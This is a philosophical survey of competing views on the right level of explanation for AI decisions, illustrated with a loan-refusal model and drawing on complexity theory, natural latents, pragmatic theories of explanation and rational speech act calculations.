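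Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" (1955), retold in Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), raises the same kind of problem. Call something grue if it is green before January 1, 2030 and blue afterwards, and bleen if it is blue before that date and green afterwards. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler to us than "all emeralds are grue", but someone who had only the words "grue" and "bleen" would find the green hypothesis more complicated, because they would have to say that emeralds are grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) makes the same point about Kolmogorov complexity. On a "natural" universal machine, a string of zeros is simpler than a string of zeros followed by ones, while on a "gruesome" machine the second string is simpler.

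Müller's *Defining Algorithmic Probability or Complexity in a Machine-Independent Way is Impossible* gives an extreme example of how the length of the shortest description depends on the choice of computer. The example starts with a million random bits and an ordinary universal computer. A second computer prints those million bits when it receives the program "0". When it receives a program starting with "1", it deletes the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. The second computer is still universal, and every other string takes only one more bit to describe than before, but the million random bits now have a complexity of 1.

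Müller tried to find a principled reason to prefer the ordinary computer. The ordinary computer would need the million bits as extra data to imitate the strange one, whereas the strange one can imitate the ordinary one with a single bit. So perhaps natural computers are the ones that others can easily imitate. Müller imagined all universal computers imitating one another at random and asked how often each would turn up in the long run. These frequencies could serve as a measure of naturalness if they settled down, but Müller proved that they don't. The reason is that one can always rename the objects that the strings stand for, as "redow" does. Müller argues that any other attempt to get rid of the constants will face the same ambiguity.

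### When someone measures the pigeon's brain

Lemeire and Buijsman nearly concede the point themselves. They imagine that researchers record signals from the pigeon's brain and find that bright colours, food and tickling all stimulate the same part, which then causes the pecking. "Something stimulating" now has a single test, so it is a uniform variable and can provide a good explanation. They conclude that an explanation might depend on which features are available to the classifier.

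The answer depends on what "available" means. The pigeon's brain presumably worked the same way before anyone recorded from it. If a feature is available whenever it exists inside the system, "something stimulating" was the right explanation all along, and the original verdict against it was wrong. But if researchers must measure a feature before it counts as available, the right level depends on what the people asking can observe.

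They could avoid the second horn by taking the features from the system, for example by using the model's input variables. That would be a reasonable rule, and the explanation would not depend on the audience. But the same refused applicant would get different explanations depending on whether the bank's software received income bands or capped income, even if both versions refused exactly the same people.

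### Replies on behalf of the shortest description

A defender can say that some languages are better than others. Aaronson compares grue to a programming language that has some strange function in place of multiplication. Anyone forced to use it would define multiplication and forget about the strange function. Aaronson thinks such concepts go "against the grain of the world", and that why they do is a question more about the world than about words. There is a physical reason to object to redow. Red and yellow light occupy separate stretches of the spectrum, with orange in between, so redow needs four endpoints and red needs only two. This is probably the best case against redow that doesn't depend on the audience. It helps less with capped income, because nothing in physics distinguishes a bank's income band 4 from its band 3.

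A more modest hope is that natural languages, though not perfect, are close enough. Delahaye and Zenil, in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008), look for a set of languages between which the constant stays small. But the verdict on redow depended on a difference of a word or two, so even a very small constant would be too large.

Aaronson also replies that grue is a "small-*n* effect", meaning that it matters less as learning problems grow. A speaker who starts with "grue" and "bleen" can define "green" once and reuse the definition, so the added length soon becomes negligible. This works for the total length of a long description, but it doesn't quite restore the verdict on redow. A speaker who has defined "red" and "yellow" still has the word "redow", so the shortest description of the combined set is still one word.

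The defender could go further and count every word's definition toward the total length, so that a word stays in the vocabulary only if it shortens the descriptions by more than its definition adds. If a developer had to explain thousands of classifiers and almost none of them treated red and yellow alike, "redow" would not be worth keeping. The systems themselves would then provide a reason to prefer "red". Someone would still have to choose which systems to include, as with the three banks in Buijsman's measure of breadth.

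Lemeire and Buijsman answer the technical worries by saying that they don't need exact values. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so they use it to compare explanations that people have already proposed, much as philosophers compare "red" with "scarlet". This can show that an explanation is needlessly long, because one shorter description proves it. Showing that a set is uniform is harder, because it requires ruling out every simple way of splitting the set. They say only that "square" is "plausibly" not K-decomposable.

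Practical comparisons also lose some of the theory's protection against dependence on the choice of language. Neth discusses Solomonoff prediction, which gives higher probability to data with shorter programs. Its defenders point out that predictors based on different universal machines come to agree as more data arrive. Neth shows that computable approximations don't always do so. An explanation of one refusal has even less protection, because no further data about that refusal will arrive to bring results in two languages into agreement.

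### What the view achieves with a language in hand

If people first agree on a language and on how many extra bits are too many, they can use this approach to reject "scarlet" as too narrow and a long list joined by "or" as too broad, without knowing which physical steps produce the outcome. The approach also makes some vague disagreements specific. For example, people who argue over whether to mention the exception in the loan model may actually disagree about whether capped income is an acceptable variable.

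The approach also doesn't expect a short explanation to cover all of an AI's behaviour. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that if an AI performs well in a sufficiently complex environment, a fully faithful description of its behaviour must be long. They measure performance by perplexity, which is low when the AI gives high probability to the correct outputs. Roughly, the length of the description plus the expected logarithm of the perplexity can't be less than the expected complexity of the correct output given the input. They recommend explaining only the parts of the behaviour that are important for an application. Lemeire and Buijsman's definition offers a way to select a part without specifying who it is important to, since it starts from one input and extends the explanation only as far as a uniform set allows.

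The result then depends on the explainee only if the language does. Two loan applicants with the same question would get the same optimal explanations if the bank fixed the language as the model's input variables, but could get different ones if it used each applicant's vocabulary. Gauderis and colleagues include both possibilities in their measure of description length for neural networks, which has an objective part for representing the system and a subjective part for connecting its components to human concepts.

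There are some reasons to include the subjective part. Lemeire and Buijsman suggest that their preference for short descriptions may be linked to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which say that speakers should be informative, relevant and brief. People follow such maxims for the listener's benefit. Suzuki and Wang likewise value shortness because people can read and remember only so much, but they add that a short explanation isn't necessarily interpretable. A bank's internal code for a refusal might be shorter than any sentence about income and debt, but it would be useless to an applicant who didn't know what it meant.

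## Third view: the explanation is in the model and only understanding varies

On the third view, the bank's internal code could explain the refusal even though the applicant wouldn't understand the explanation. People who take this view treat whether something explains an outcome as a fact about the system, and whether someone understands the explanation as partly a fact about that person. Erasmus and colleagues argue for this distinction using standard accounts of scientific explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a neural network that generalises well already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can try to extract.

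### Why a complicated explanation is still an explanation

Erasmus and colleagues take four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science and apply each to the network that grades breast density in mammograms:

| Account | What explains an outcome | For the mammogram network |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | A deduction from true premises, at least one of them a law | The deduction of a grade from the weights and the image |
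| Inductive-statistical | Statistical laws and facts that make the outcome likely | The training procedure and training images, which make accurate grades likely |
| Causal-mechanical | Causal processes and their interactions | The operations of each layer and the signals between nodes |
| New mechanist | Parts and activities that regularly produce the outcome, without gaps | The nodes and layers, what they do, and how the process starts and ends |

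The statistical explanation is about why the network is usually right (in clinical use, its grades matched the experts' 90% of the time), whereas the deductive one is about why the network gave a particular image its grade.

They then defend what they call the indefeasibility thesis, that making an explanation more complicated never stops it from being an explanation. Suppose a steel ball rolls across a table because someone has brought a magnet near it. A short explanation cites the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals. A longer one cites the laws of magnetic force and motion, the friction of the table and the distance to the magnet. The longer one is harder to follow, but the ball's movement can still be deduced from laws and facts, as Hempel required. Many people in AI believe that accurate systems are less explainable because they are more complicated. If the thesis is right,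 a complicated network is as explainable as a simple one and is only harder to understand.

The thesis is least convincing for statistical explanations. A statistical explanation succeeds by making the outcome likely, but adding a fact can make that outcome unlikely. Erasmus and colleagues reply that the explanation is then less successful but still an explanation, which stretches the meaning of "explanation". The problem hardly matters for the mammogram network, because the deductive account covers each of its grades.

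The deductive account rules out some descriptions of the loan model but allows many others. The rule that refuses everyone below income band 3 can't explain the refusal, because it's false. "The model refuses everyone whose income band is below their debt band" is true and implies the refusal, so it explains it. The full rule with its exception and the printout of every computation also explain it. Even "the model refuses everyone who owns a hat and whose income band is below their debt band" would explain it, if the applicant owns a hat. Erasmus and colleagues accept cases like this. In their example, an explanation of why some salt dissolved mentions that the salt was under a hex. They think the hex makes it a much worse explanation, but still an explanation.

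They also say that the thesis isn't about the quality of explanations. If being at the right level is part of what makes an explanation good, the thesis doesn't help find that level.

### Where the level comes from

Erasmus and colleagues address the choice of level when they discuss mechanisms. Someone can describe the mammogram network as a single step from image to grade, as nodes that pass signals to one another, or as electrical circuits. Following earlier philosophers of biology, they say that a mechanistic explanation "bottoms out" at whatever a discipline treats as fundamental or unproblematic. They would stop at the network's nodes and layers unless there was some sign that its grades depended on the hardware. The stopping point therefore depends partly on the system and partly on what members of a discipline treat as unproblematic, so chip designers would presumably stop somewhere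 else.

People are also involved in what Erasmus and colleagues call interpretation, which means turning one explanation into another that is more understandable. Someone could interpret the full loan rule in several ways:

- **Locally**, by covering fewer cases: "In income band 2, the model refuses anyone whose debt is above band 2."
- **By approximation**, by dropping the exception for income 4 and debt 4.
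- **By isomorphism**, by putting the same information in a more familiar form, such as the rule that screens out debt band 4 first.

The first two change the level of explanation, and whether either is an improvement depends on who has to understand the explanation. Erasmus and colleagues want methods that make explanations more understandable "in a user-relative way".

Defenders of this view can answer philosophers who say that an explanation must produce understanding. On most recent theories, understanding something requires having an explanation of it and meeting a further condition, such as grasping that explanation. So people can explain things they don't understand, and often do while they are learning. This is a reasonable way to use the word "explanation". But someone who thinks the right level depends on the audience could adopt it too, agree that the printout explains the refusal,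 and still say that the applicant should get something else.

### The explanation inside the network

As a network learns to handle inputs it hasn't seen before, it develops internal structure. For example, one image classifier developed detectors for car windows, wheels and bodies, and used them to recognise cars. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "ur-explanation" for the idealised account of how such learned parts produce a network's output. They say this is the explanation researchers should look for, and that an explanation has to match it to be explanatorily faithful.

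They argue that a network has only one ur-explanation by adapting the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism. In Hilary Putnam's version, the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the argument twice:

1. Neural networks predict new cases extremely well. This would be a miracle if their internal representations didn't roughly correspond to real structure in the world, so there is an explanation inside them to find.
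2. Suppose a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the network's activations at every layer, and the activations behave like representations when the researcher intervenes on them. It would be a miracle if the explanation didn't roughly match the ur-explanation.

This is a decent argument that networks contain real structure, but it doesn't show that only one explanation fits that structure. Theories at different levels can all be successful and roughly true. For example, thermodynamics and molecular physics both make good predictions about a gas. Researchers have also found several incompatible mechanistic explanations that fit the same network, which is a more direct problem for the idea that only one explanation is correct.

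Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own example raises another difficulty. Every network has what they call a straightforward explanation, a complete trace of its computation on a given input. The trace formally proves that this input leads to this output and matches every intermediate activation exactly, so no explanation of that output could be more faithful by their measure. They don't think it is a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating, and they prefer a compact one in terms of the features the network has learned. That seems right, but it means faithfulness doesn't determine the level of explanation. Someone still has to say which features count, which is the variables problem, and what counts as compact, which depends on the language used to express the explanation.

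### "At a given scale of precision"

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and prior beliefs, and on what the interpreter wants to do with it. To make the second point, they quote a saying by Dmitry Vaintrob, which they call Dmitry's Koan, that there is only "interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". Someone who has to guarantee that a critical system is safe may need a very precise explanation, while a rougher one may be enough to monitor or steer the system.

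They extend the koan, crediting the researcher Nora Belrose, by adding that someone must also choose how to measure precision. Suppose only one loan applicant in 1,000 has income 4 and debt 4. Without its exception, the rule is wrong about one of the 16 types of applicant, but about only one applicant in 1,000. Whether the exception is worth including could easily depend on which figure one uses.

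The interpreter's beliefs can also enter an explanation through the tools. Sparse autoencoders are a common method for separating a network's activations into features. The method assumes that only a few features are active at a time and that they combine by addition, so anyone who uses it has already partly decided what sort of variable to look for.

Even with these concessions, there is a fact about which steps the network takes, and an explanation that gets them wrong is wrong for everybody. But the right level of explanation now depends on the interpreter's concepts and aims. Concepts could matter less if either of two conjectures is true, that everyone shares the relevant concepts or that everyone could learn them. The level would still depend on aims, since two engineers with identical concepts may need different amounts of precision.

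### Explanatory optimism

The first conjecture is Ayonrinde and Jaburi's principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an AI system, as long as the system falls within some "explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, they can understand most of what is important. The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts" that affect their behaviour but that no human could ever grasp.

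The idea comes from the physicist David Deutsch. Just as any universal computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, perhaps any mind above some threshold can understand any other mind of the same class, given enough time, good explanations and something to write on. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect the explanations to be fairly short, growing in length more slowly than the network's number of parameters.

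They don't define the complexity class, and they say they offer no arguments for the principle. They state it because their field depends on it. If most of what matters in a network is beyond human understanding, researchers who try to explain networks to humans will fail. That is a good reason to investigate the principle, but not to believe it. Experiments that teach people a model's concepts are relevant, though they can only show that particular concepts are learnable.

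Even if the principle is true, it doesn't determine a single right level of explanation. It implies that each important behaviour has an explanation that a human could come to understand. An engineer with a month might understand several explanations at different levels, while an applicant with ten minutes might understand only the shortest. The principle also covers only "important" behaviours, and people with different aims will disagree about which those are.

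### Natural latents

The second conjecture, John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, is about the concepts that observers learn rather than those they could learn. It predicts that many observers of the same environment, human or artificial, will converge on roughly the same concepts to summarize it. If so, an explanation that uses those concepts would suit all of them.

The latest formal version is by Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*. Two observers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. To make sense of how the parts are related, each uses a latent variable, which is one that they infer rather than observe. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

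- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, neither part carries any further information about the other: P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ: H(Λ | *X*₁) and H(Λ | *X*₂) are both zero, or at most some small error ε. H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains, in bits.

For example, measuring either of two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium gives the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the positions of the molecules in one chunk give practically no information about those in the other. So temperature is approximately a natural latent, but a list of the molecular positions in one chunk isn't, because nobody can recover it from the other chunk.

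Wentworth and Lorell prove that any variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. Suppose Bob uses some strange variable that makes the two chunks independent. Once its value is known, the temperature Alice works out from one chunk must be independent of the temperature she works out from the other. But these are the same temperature, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary. So Bob's variable must determine the temperature.

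It follows that a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, since every other such variable contains at least the same information, and that two natural latents for the same parts determine each other. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. If Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating variable he uses, hers must be natural. Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his variable, so Alice's must be recoverable from each.

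The results also hold approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Knowing the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

This approach avoids the problem with relying on the shortest description. The two conditions are about probabilities, so renaming colours or defining "redow" doesn't change which variables are natural. The approach also sometimes selects a coarse level, such as temperature, for a reason unrelated to the audience.

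An older, looser definition requires only that once someone knows one part, the other adds nothing about the latent. They don't have to be able to work out the latent from either part. Suppose a mirror fogs up and a person gets goose pimples over about the same range of temperatures. Neither reveals the temperature in degrees, but each reveals whether it is in that range, so the coarser variable "in the range or not" meets the stricter definition. In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented a proof that wherever there is a latent of the looser kind, there is also one of the stricter kind with a comparable error. Alfred and Jeremy report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they spent about 20 hours working through the proof and found a fatal flaw in one step. A new proof followed in August 2026.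 The theorems about Alice and Bob don't depend on the flawed step.

### What the theorems leave open

Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only when some quantity can be computed from either part of the observations and the parts are independent once that quantity is known. The observers must also agree on how to divide their observations into parts, and in the loan model this division can change the result. Suppose two observers start with no idea which types the bank refuses, and they divide its records into two batches. If each batch has 10,000 decisions, both will almost certainly include every type, even if only one applicant in 1,000 has income 4 and debt 4. The full table of 16 verdicts is then very nearly a natural latent. If each batch has 100 decisions, about nine batches in ten will contain nobody of that type. Neither batch then reliably reveals the exception,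 and the table without that verdict comes closer to being a natural latent. So the level of explanation depends on how large someone chooses to make the batches.

The theorems also leave open whether observers will converge. They show that Bob's variable contains the information in Alice's, but his may contain much more, and he may never separate out the part that matches hers. Wentworth and Lorell still expect many systems to use natural latents, because a system that can pass on only limited information has reason to keep the smallest sufficient summary. They present this as intuition rather than a theorem.

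Their evidence for convergence is mostly informal. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have likely meanings in mind. Researchers find human-interpretable features in neural networks, and engineers can merge separate networks successfully. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) suggests that networks' representations become more alike as the networks get larger and predict better. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) proves that a learner can identify the hidden concepts behind data without assuming what kind of concepts they are, if the classes in the data are diverse enough, and supports this with tests on synthetic and real data. This is a reason to expect learners with sufficiently varied data to agree, though it doesn't show that existing networks and people do.

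Ayonrinde and Jaburi, however, say that the concepts networks use currently differ from human ones, and cite *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary*, a 2025 paper by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, as evidence that the two don't necessarily match. They think the gap may close as networks grow, but it isn't clear how large the networks would have to be. The overlap that researchers do find is weaker evidence than it looks, because many networks learn from text and pictures that people made and would probably pick up human concepts even if observers in general didn't converge.

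Suppose the hypothesis is true anyway, and everyone who studies the bank's records arrives at the same table of 16 verdicts. The two error-free loan rules both express that table, so the theorems give no reason to prefer one over the other. But as Erasmus and colleagues point out, people can understand one version of something and not an equivalent one, much as they can understand an English sentence but not its translation. Agreement about the table also doesn't determine how much of it to mention to an applicant with income 2 and debt 3, who may only want to know which debts to pay off.

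## Fourth view: the listener's knowledge and decisions fix the level

On the fourth view, an explanation is something one person tells another, and the best one is whichever helps the listener most, given what they already know and what they have to decide. An applicant who only wants to know which debts to pay off has little use for a table of 16 verdicts, though people who hold the third view would say the table still explains the refusal. Strevens, who disagrees with the fourth view, compares a philosopher who studies how scientists communicate to an astronomer who studies atmospheric distortion to see the stars better. Harding and colleagues quote this comparison but start from communication and ask how much of explanation follows from it.

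### Explanations as answers

Van Fraassen (1980) holds in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, not an argument or a list of facts. The same words can express different questions, and context determines which one someone is asking. A why-question has a topic (the fact to explain), a contrast class (the alternatives to that fact) and a relevance relation (the kind of fact that would count as an answer).

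In the loan model, the answer depends on the contrast class. An applicant with income 2 and debt 3 might ask why the bank refused them but not a neighbour with income 2 and debt 2. The answer is the applicant's debt. If the comparison is with a colleague who has income 3 and debt 3, the answer is the applicant's income. These are two different questions, like the applicant's and the auditor's.

The relevance relation is more controversial. Van Fraassen tells a story about a guest who complains that a tower casts a long shadow over his host's terrace. The host explains the shadow by the height of the tower, which he says he built in memory of Marie Antoinette. A maid says he really built it where he killed a woman he loved, and made it tall enough for its shadow to cover the terrace where he had declared his love. In this context, the length of the shadow seems to explain the height of the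 tower, which reverses the usual order. But someone who thinks explanations cite causes can reply that the host's wish for a long shadow, rather than the shadow itself, made the tower tall.

Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that without limits on the relevance relation, anything could explain anything. They argued that if van Fraassen added suitable limits, he would have to accept that theories can have an objective virtue besides fitting observations, which he denies.

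Harding and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring every explanation to give causal information. They discuss an example that van Fraassen took from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. After a fatal road accident, a physician cites a haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a defective brake and a town planner some tall shrubbery. Van Fraassen thinks each answer depends on a different relevance relation. Harding and colleagues think all four people cite parts of the same causal model, and that the best part to cite depends on what the listener has to decide. If the physician had seen the crash and had to testify about whether the driver was distracted, talking about internal injuries would be unhelpful.

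The philosopher Peter Achinstein treats explaining as an act that someone performs to make something understandable to somebody. In *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation*, he argues that his own theory is genuinely pragmatic and van Fraassen's isn't. He thinks calling something a good explanation is pragmatic in a strong sense, and defends this with Ernest Rutherford's 1911 explanation of how particles scattered in his experiments. The disagreement resembles Woodward and Ross's distinction between theories in which context only fixes which question is being asked and theories in which some dependence on context remains once the question is fixed.

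Gärdenfors (1980), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations*, makes the dependence on the listener more definite by requiring an explanation to raise the "belief value" of the fact it explains. This is roughly how strongly the listener would have expected the fact before learning that it was true. In one of his examples, the right answer to why Mr Johansson has lung cancer depends on what the person asking already knows. If they don't know that he worked with asbestos for years, hearing about his job explains the cancer. If they know about the job but not the dangers of asbestos, they need to hear how asbestos causes cancer.

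### Halpern and Pearl's four conditions

Raising the listener's expectations isn't enough for an explanation. A falling barometer makes rain less surprising but doesn't explain it. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, therefore combine the listener's beliefs with a theory of causation. They represent what a person knows by the set of situations that the person considers possible. A fact explains an outcome for that person if it meets four conditions:

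1. The outcome occurs in every situation the person considers possible, so they already accept that it happened.
2. In each of those situations where the proposed fact is true, it includes a cause of the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the proposed fact meets the second condition.
4. The person considers the proposed fact possible but doesn't already know it.

Suppose a forest burns down only if two arsonists both drop matches. For someone who thinks lightning might have started the fire, "both arsonists dropped matches" can be an explanation. Someone who has ruled out every cause except these two arsonists already knows that both did it, so by the fourth condition there is nothing left to explain to them.

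The second condition is strict. Halpern and Pearl borrow another of Gärdenfors's examples, in which Victoria has a tan after a holiday in the Canary Islands. "She went to the Canaries" fails the condition if it might have been cloudy there and she might have got her tan at a salon. The full explanation is that she went to the Canaries and it was sunny. They call the shorter version a partial explanation and measure its goodness by the probability that no such exception applies. If the listener is 90% sure that it was sunny, given the trip and the tan, the partial explanation has a goodness of 0.9.

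This definition can make the amount of detail depend on the listener, but it doesn't determine which variables are in the model. Halpern and Pearl don't allow explanations that contain "or", partly because long lists of possible causes would otherwise count. So "one arsonist or the other did it" is not an explanation of a fire that a single match could start. They suggest that anyone who wants a coarser explanation replace the two arsonist variables with one that records whether there was an arsonist. Whoever builds the model therefore decides whether the coarser level is available.

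Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, extend the definition to other ways of representing counterfactuals. In their version, an explanation must be enough to bring about the outcome in every situation the listener considers possible. An explanation the listener already knows still counts, but they call it trivial. The choice of language also matters, because they test for causes by holding some true statements fixed. If those could include every possible "or" statement, anything would count as a cause.

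### How people choose which causes to mention

The philosophers above mostly rely on examples. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 250 publications on explanation from the social sciences and drew four findings that he thought most AI researchers didn't know about. People ask why one thing happened instead of another (the "foil"). They rarely expect a complete list of causes, and usually select one or two. They find causes more satisfying than statistics. Finally, explaining is social, so people adapt what they say to what they think the listener believes.

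If people explain things to each other in this way, it makes sense to build AI systems that do something similar. Miller adds that the experts who understand a model best are poorly suited to judge whether its explanations help ordinary users. But his findings are about what people do, and he says biases influence which causes they select. The findings alone don't show that the selected causes are the right ones.

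Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, also doubts that every explanation involves a contrast. Someone may just want to know how the model turns inputs into decisions, and we can tell them if the model is simple enough. A contrast can also hide something important, because telling an applicant what they would have to change to get the loan leaves out whether the bank should have used a different model.

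### Calculating how good an explanation is

Harding and colleagues calculate which causes to select using the rational speech acts framework, in which speakers choose their words by predicting how listeners will interpret them. A situation *s* consists of a causal model and the background facts that determine the values of its variables. The listener gives each possible situation a prior probability, Prior(*s*), and already knows that the explanandum is true. The listener must also choose an action *a*, whose reward R(*a*, *s*) depends on the actual situation.

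The calculation has five steps:

1. **The literal listener.** This listener takes a message *m* at face value. "Because I was in Rome" is true in a situation only if being in Rome was an actual cause there. The listener rules out the situations where the message is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest: P₀(*s* | *m*) ∝ Prior(*s*) if *m* is true in *s*, and 0 otherwise. (The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".)
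2. **The listener's choice.** They choose an action with a probability π₀(*a* | *m*) proportional to exp(β × the expected reward of *a*). The larger β is, the more reliably they choose the best action.
3. **The speaker.** The speaker knows the real situation and predicts the reward the literal listener would get: U(*m*, *s*) = the sum over actions of π₀(*a* | *m*) × R(*a*, *s*). They choose a message with a probability P_S(*m* | *s*) proportional to exp(β_S × [U(*m*, *s*) − Cost(*m*)]), where the cost covers the effort of producing and understanding the message.
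4. **The pragmatic listener.** This listener also thinks about why the speaker chose that message over the others: P_L(*s* | *m*) ∝ Prior(*s*) × P_S(*m* | *s*). They then choose an action as in step 2.
5. **Goodness.** The goodness of an explanation is the pragmatic listener's expected reward in the real situation, minus the expected reward they would have got with no explanation.

In most of their examples, Harding and colleagues make β and β_S infinite, so that both people always choose the best option.

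The speaker may not know what the listener has to decide. If there are a few possible decisions, the speaker can weight them by likelihood. If there are too many to list, Harding and colleagues suggest substituting a "manipulation game", in which the listener picks one variable to change and gets a reward equal to the probability that changing it would change the outcome.

This game accounts for a pattern in psychology experiments, where people tended to cite the more unusual of two causes when both were necessary for the outcome and the more usual one when either was enough. Suppose 10% of houses in an area have thatched roofs and there is a drought in 60% of summers. If a house burns down only when it has a thatched roof and there is a drought, changing the roof changes the outcome with probability 0.6, and changing the drought does so with probability 0.1, so the speaker should mention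 the roof. If either one is enough to cause a fire, the probabilities are 0.4 for the roof and 0.9 for the drought, so the speaker should mention the drought. The pattern follows from the account without having to be built in, which counts in the account's favour.

### Two people ask about a tan

Harding and colleagues introduce their model with a version of Victoria's tan. Alice has a tan, and Bob asks her why. He knows that she gets a tan if she goes to Rome and it is sunny there, or if she goes to a tanning salon. Five situations fit what he knows. Harding and colleagues don't give these situations probabilities, but if the trip, the sun and the salon each had an independent probability of 1/2 before Bob saw the tan, the five are equally likely once he has seen it. Dana asks Alice the same question, but has seen photos of her in sunny Rome.

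| Situation | In Rome | Sunny there | Salon | Probability for Bob | Probability for Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | yes | 1/5 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | 1/5 | 0 |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | 1/5 | 0 |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | 1/5 | 1/2 |

Suppose situation 5 is the real one, and Bob and Dana only want to know what happened. Each gets a reward of 1 for picking the right situation and 0 otherwise. Alice knows what each of them knows, and has time to mention only one cause.

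If Bob takes "because I was in Rome" literally, he is left with situations 4 and 5 and has a 1/2 chance of picking the right one. If he takes "because I went to a salon" literally, he is left with situations 1, 2, 3 and 5 and has a 1/4 chance. So Alice should mention Rome. Bob can work this out too, so if she mentioned the salon, he would conclude that Rome wasn't a cause and rule out situation 5.

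Dana already knows about sunny Rome and only needs to find out about the salon. If Alice mentions the salon, Dana picks situation 5. If Alice mentions Rome, Dana assumes that there was no salon to mention and picks situation 4. With no explanation, Bob's expected reward is 0.2 and Dana's is 0.5, so the goodness of each explanation is:

| Explanation | For Bob | For Dana |
|---|---|---|
| "Because I was in Rome" | +0.3 | −0.5 |
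| "Because I went to a salon" | −0.2 | +0.5 |

Both explanations are true and name a real cause. Each is better for one listener and worse than no explanation for the other, even though both listeners ask the same question and want the same thing.

The right amount of detail can also differ between listeners. If Alice has time to mention both causes, doing so raises Bob's reward as a literal listener from 1/2 to 1, so it's worthwhile if the penalty for the extra effort is less than 1/2. Dana needs to hear only about the salon, no matter how little effort it takes to add Rome.

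If Alice hadn't gone to the salon, "because I was in Rome" would have been a good explanation for Dana. Dana already knew Alice had been in Rome, but she could have inferred from the answer that Alice hadn't gone to the salon. Halpern and Pearl's fourth condition rules this explanation out, which is one reason Harding and colleagues reject the condition as a strict requirement.

### Why "red" is usually better than "scarlet"

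Harding and colleagues use the same method to explain the preference for "red" over "scarlet". Bob sees a pigeon peck at a scarlet target. He thinks it equally likely that the pigeon pecks at scarlet only, scarlet and crimson, scarlet and blue, or all three. He has to buy targets to show off the pigeon, and gets a reward of 1 if he buys exactly the colours it pecks at, and 0 otherwise.

In fact the pigeon pecks at scarlet and crimson targets. Alice can say that it pecked because the target was "scarlet", "red", "scarlet or blue", or "coloured". If she says "red", Bob works out that blue targets don't work, since otherwise she would have said "coloured". He buys scarlet and crimson targets, and his expected reward rises from 1/4 to 1. If she says "scarlet", he concludes that only scarlet works, and his reward falls to 0.

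"Red" is better because of the decision Bob has to make. Suppose the shop sells only scarlet and blue targets, so he only has to decide whether to buy blue ones, and he gets a reward of 1 for deciding correctly. "Red" and "scarlet" are then equally good, because after either answer he concludes that Alice would have said something else if blue worked, and his expected reward rises from 1/2 to 1.

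This suggests why "red" seems like the right answer whoever is asking. Most people might someday come across a crimson target, so the more general explanation would be more useful to nearly everyone. Yablo and Woodward could reply that "red" is still better for someone who will never see a crimson target, and the calculation can't refute them. But it shows that people could prefer "red" even if no single level is right for everyone. Harding and colleagues accept that for listeners with unusual beliefs or aims, the best explanation may lack some of the qualities philosophers usually look for.

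In the loan model, two applicants with income 2 and debt 3 both ask why the model refused them. The first plans to pay off some debt, and needs to know only that the model refuses people whose income is below their debt. The second has a job offer that would move them to income band 4, and is thinking of borrowing up to debt band 4 before applying again. This applicant needs to know about the exception, because otherwise they might take on the extra debt and be surprised by another refusal.

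Someone who believes in a single right level could fairly say that the second applicant is asking an additional question, about what the model does with income 4 and debt 4. But if every difference in people's plans creates a different question, then saying that the level depends only on the question comes close to saying that it depends on the person.

### Can a false or flattering explanation win?

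If a good explanation is one that helps the listener, a false one might sometimes be the best. The formulas above allow this, because the literal listener assumes that the message is true, but the speaker chooses messages only by how useful they are and how much effort they take. The speaker usually rejects false messages because they lead to bad decisions, as they would have in the tan and pigeon examples.

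Sometimes, though, a speaker might still choose a false rule. Suppose an applicant with income 2 and debt 3 can't pay off any debt but could find a better-paid job. The rule "approves income band 3 and above" is wrong about five types of applicant, but it would lead this one to look for a job in band 3, which would get them the loan. The correct rule would lead to the same decision but takes longer to explain, so if the formula for the speaker's choice applied to rules as well as causes, the speaker would choose the false rule.

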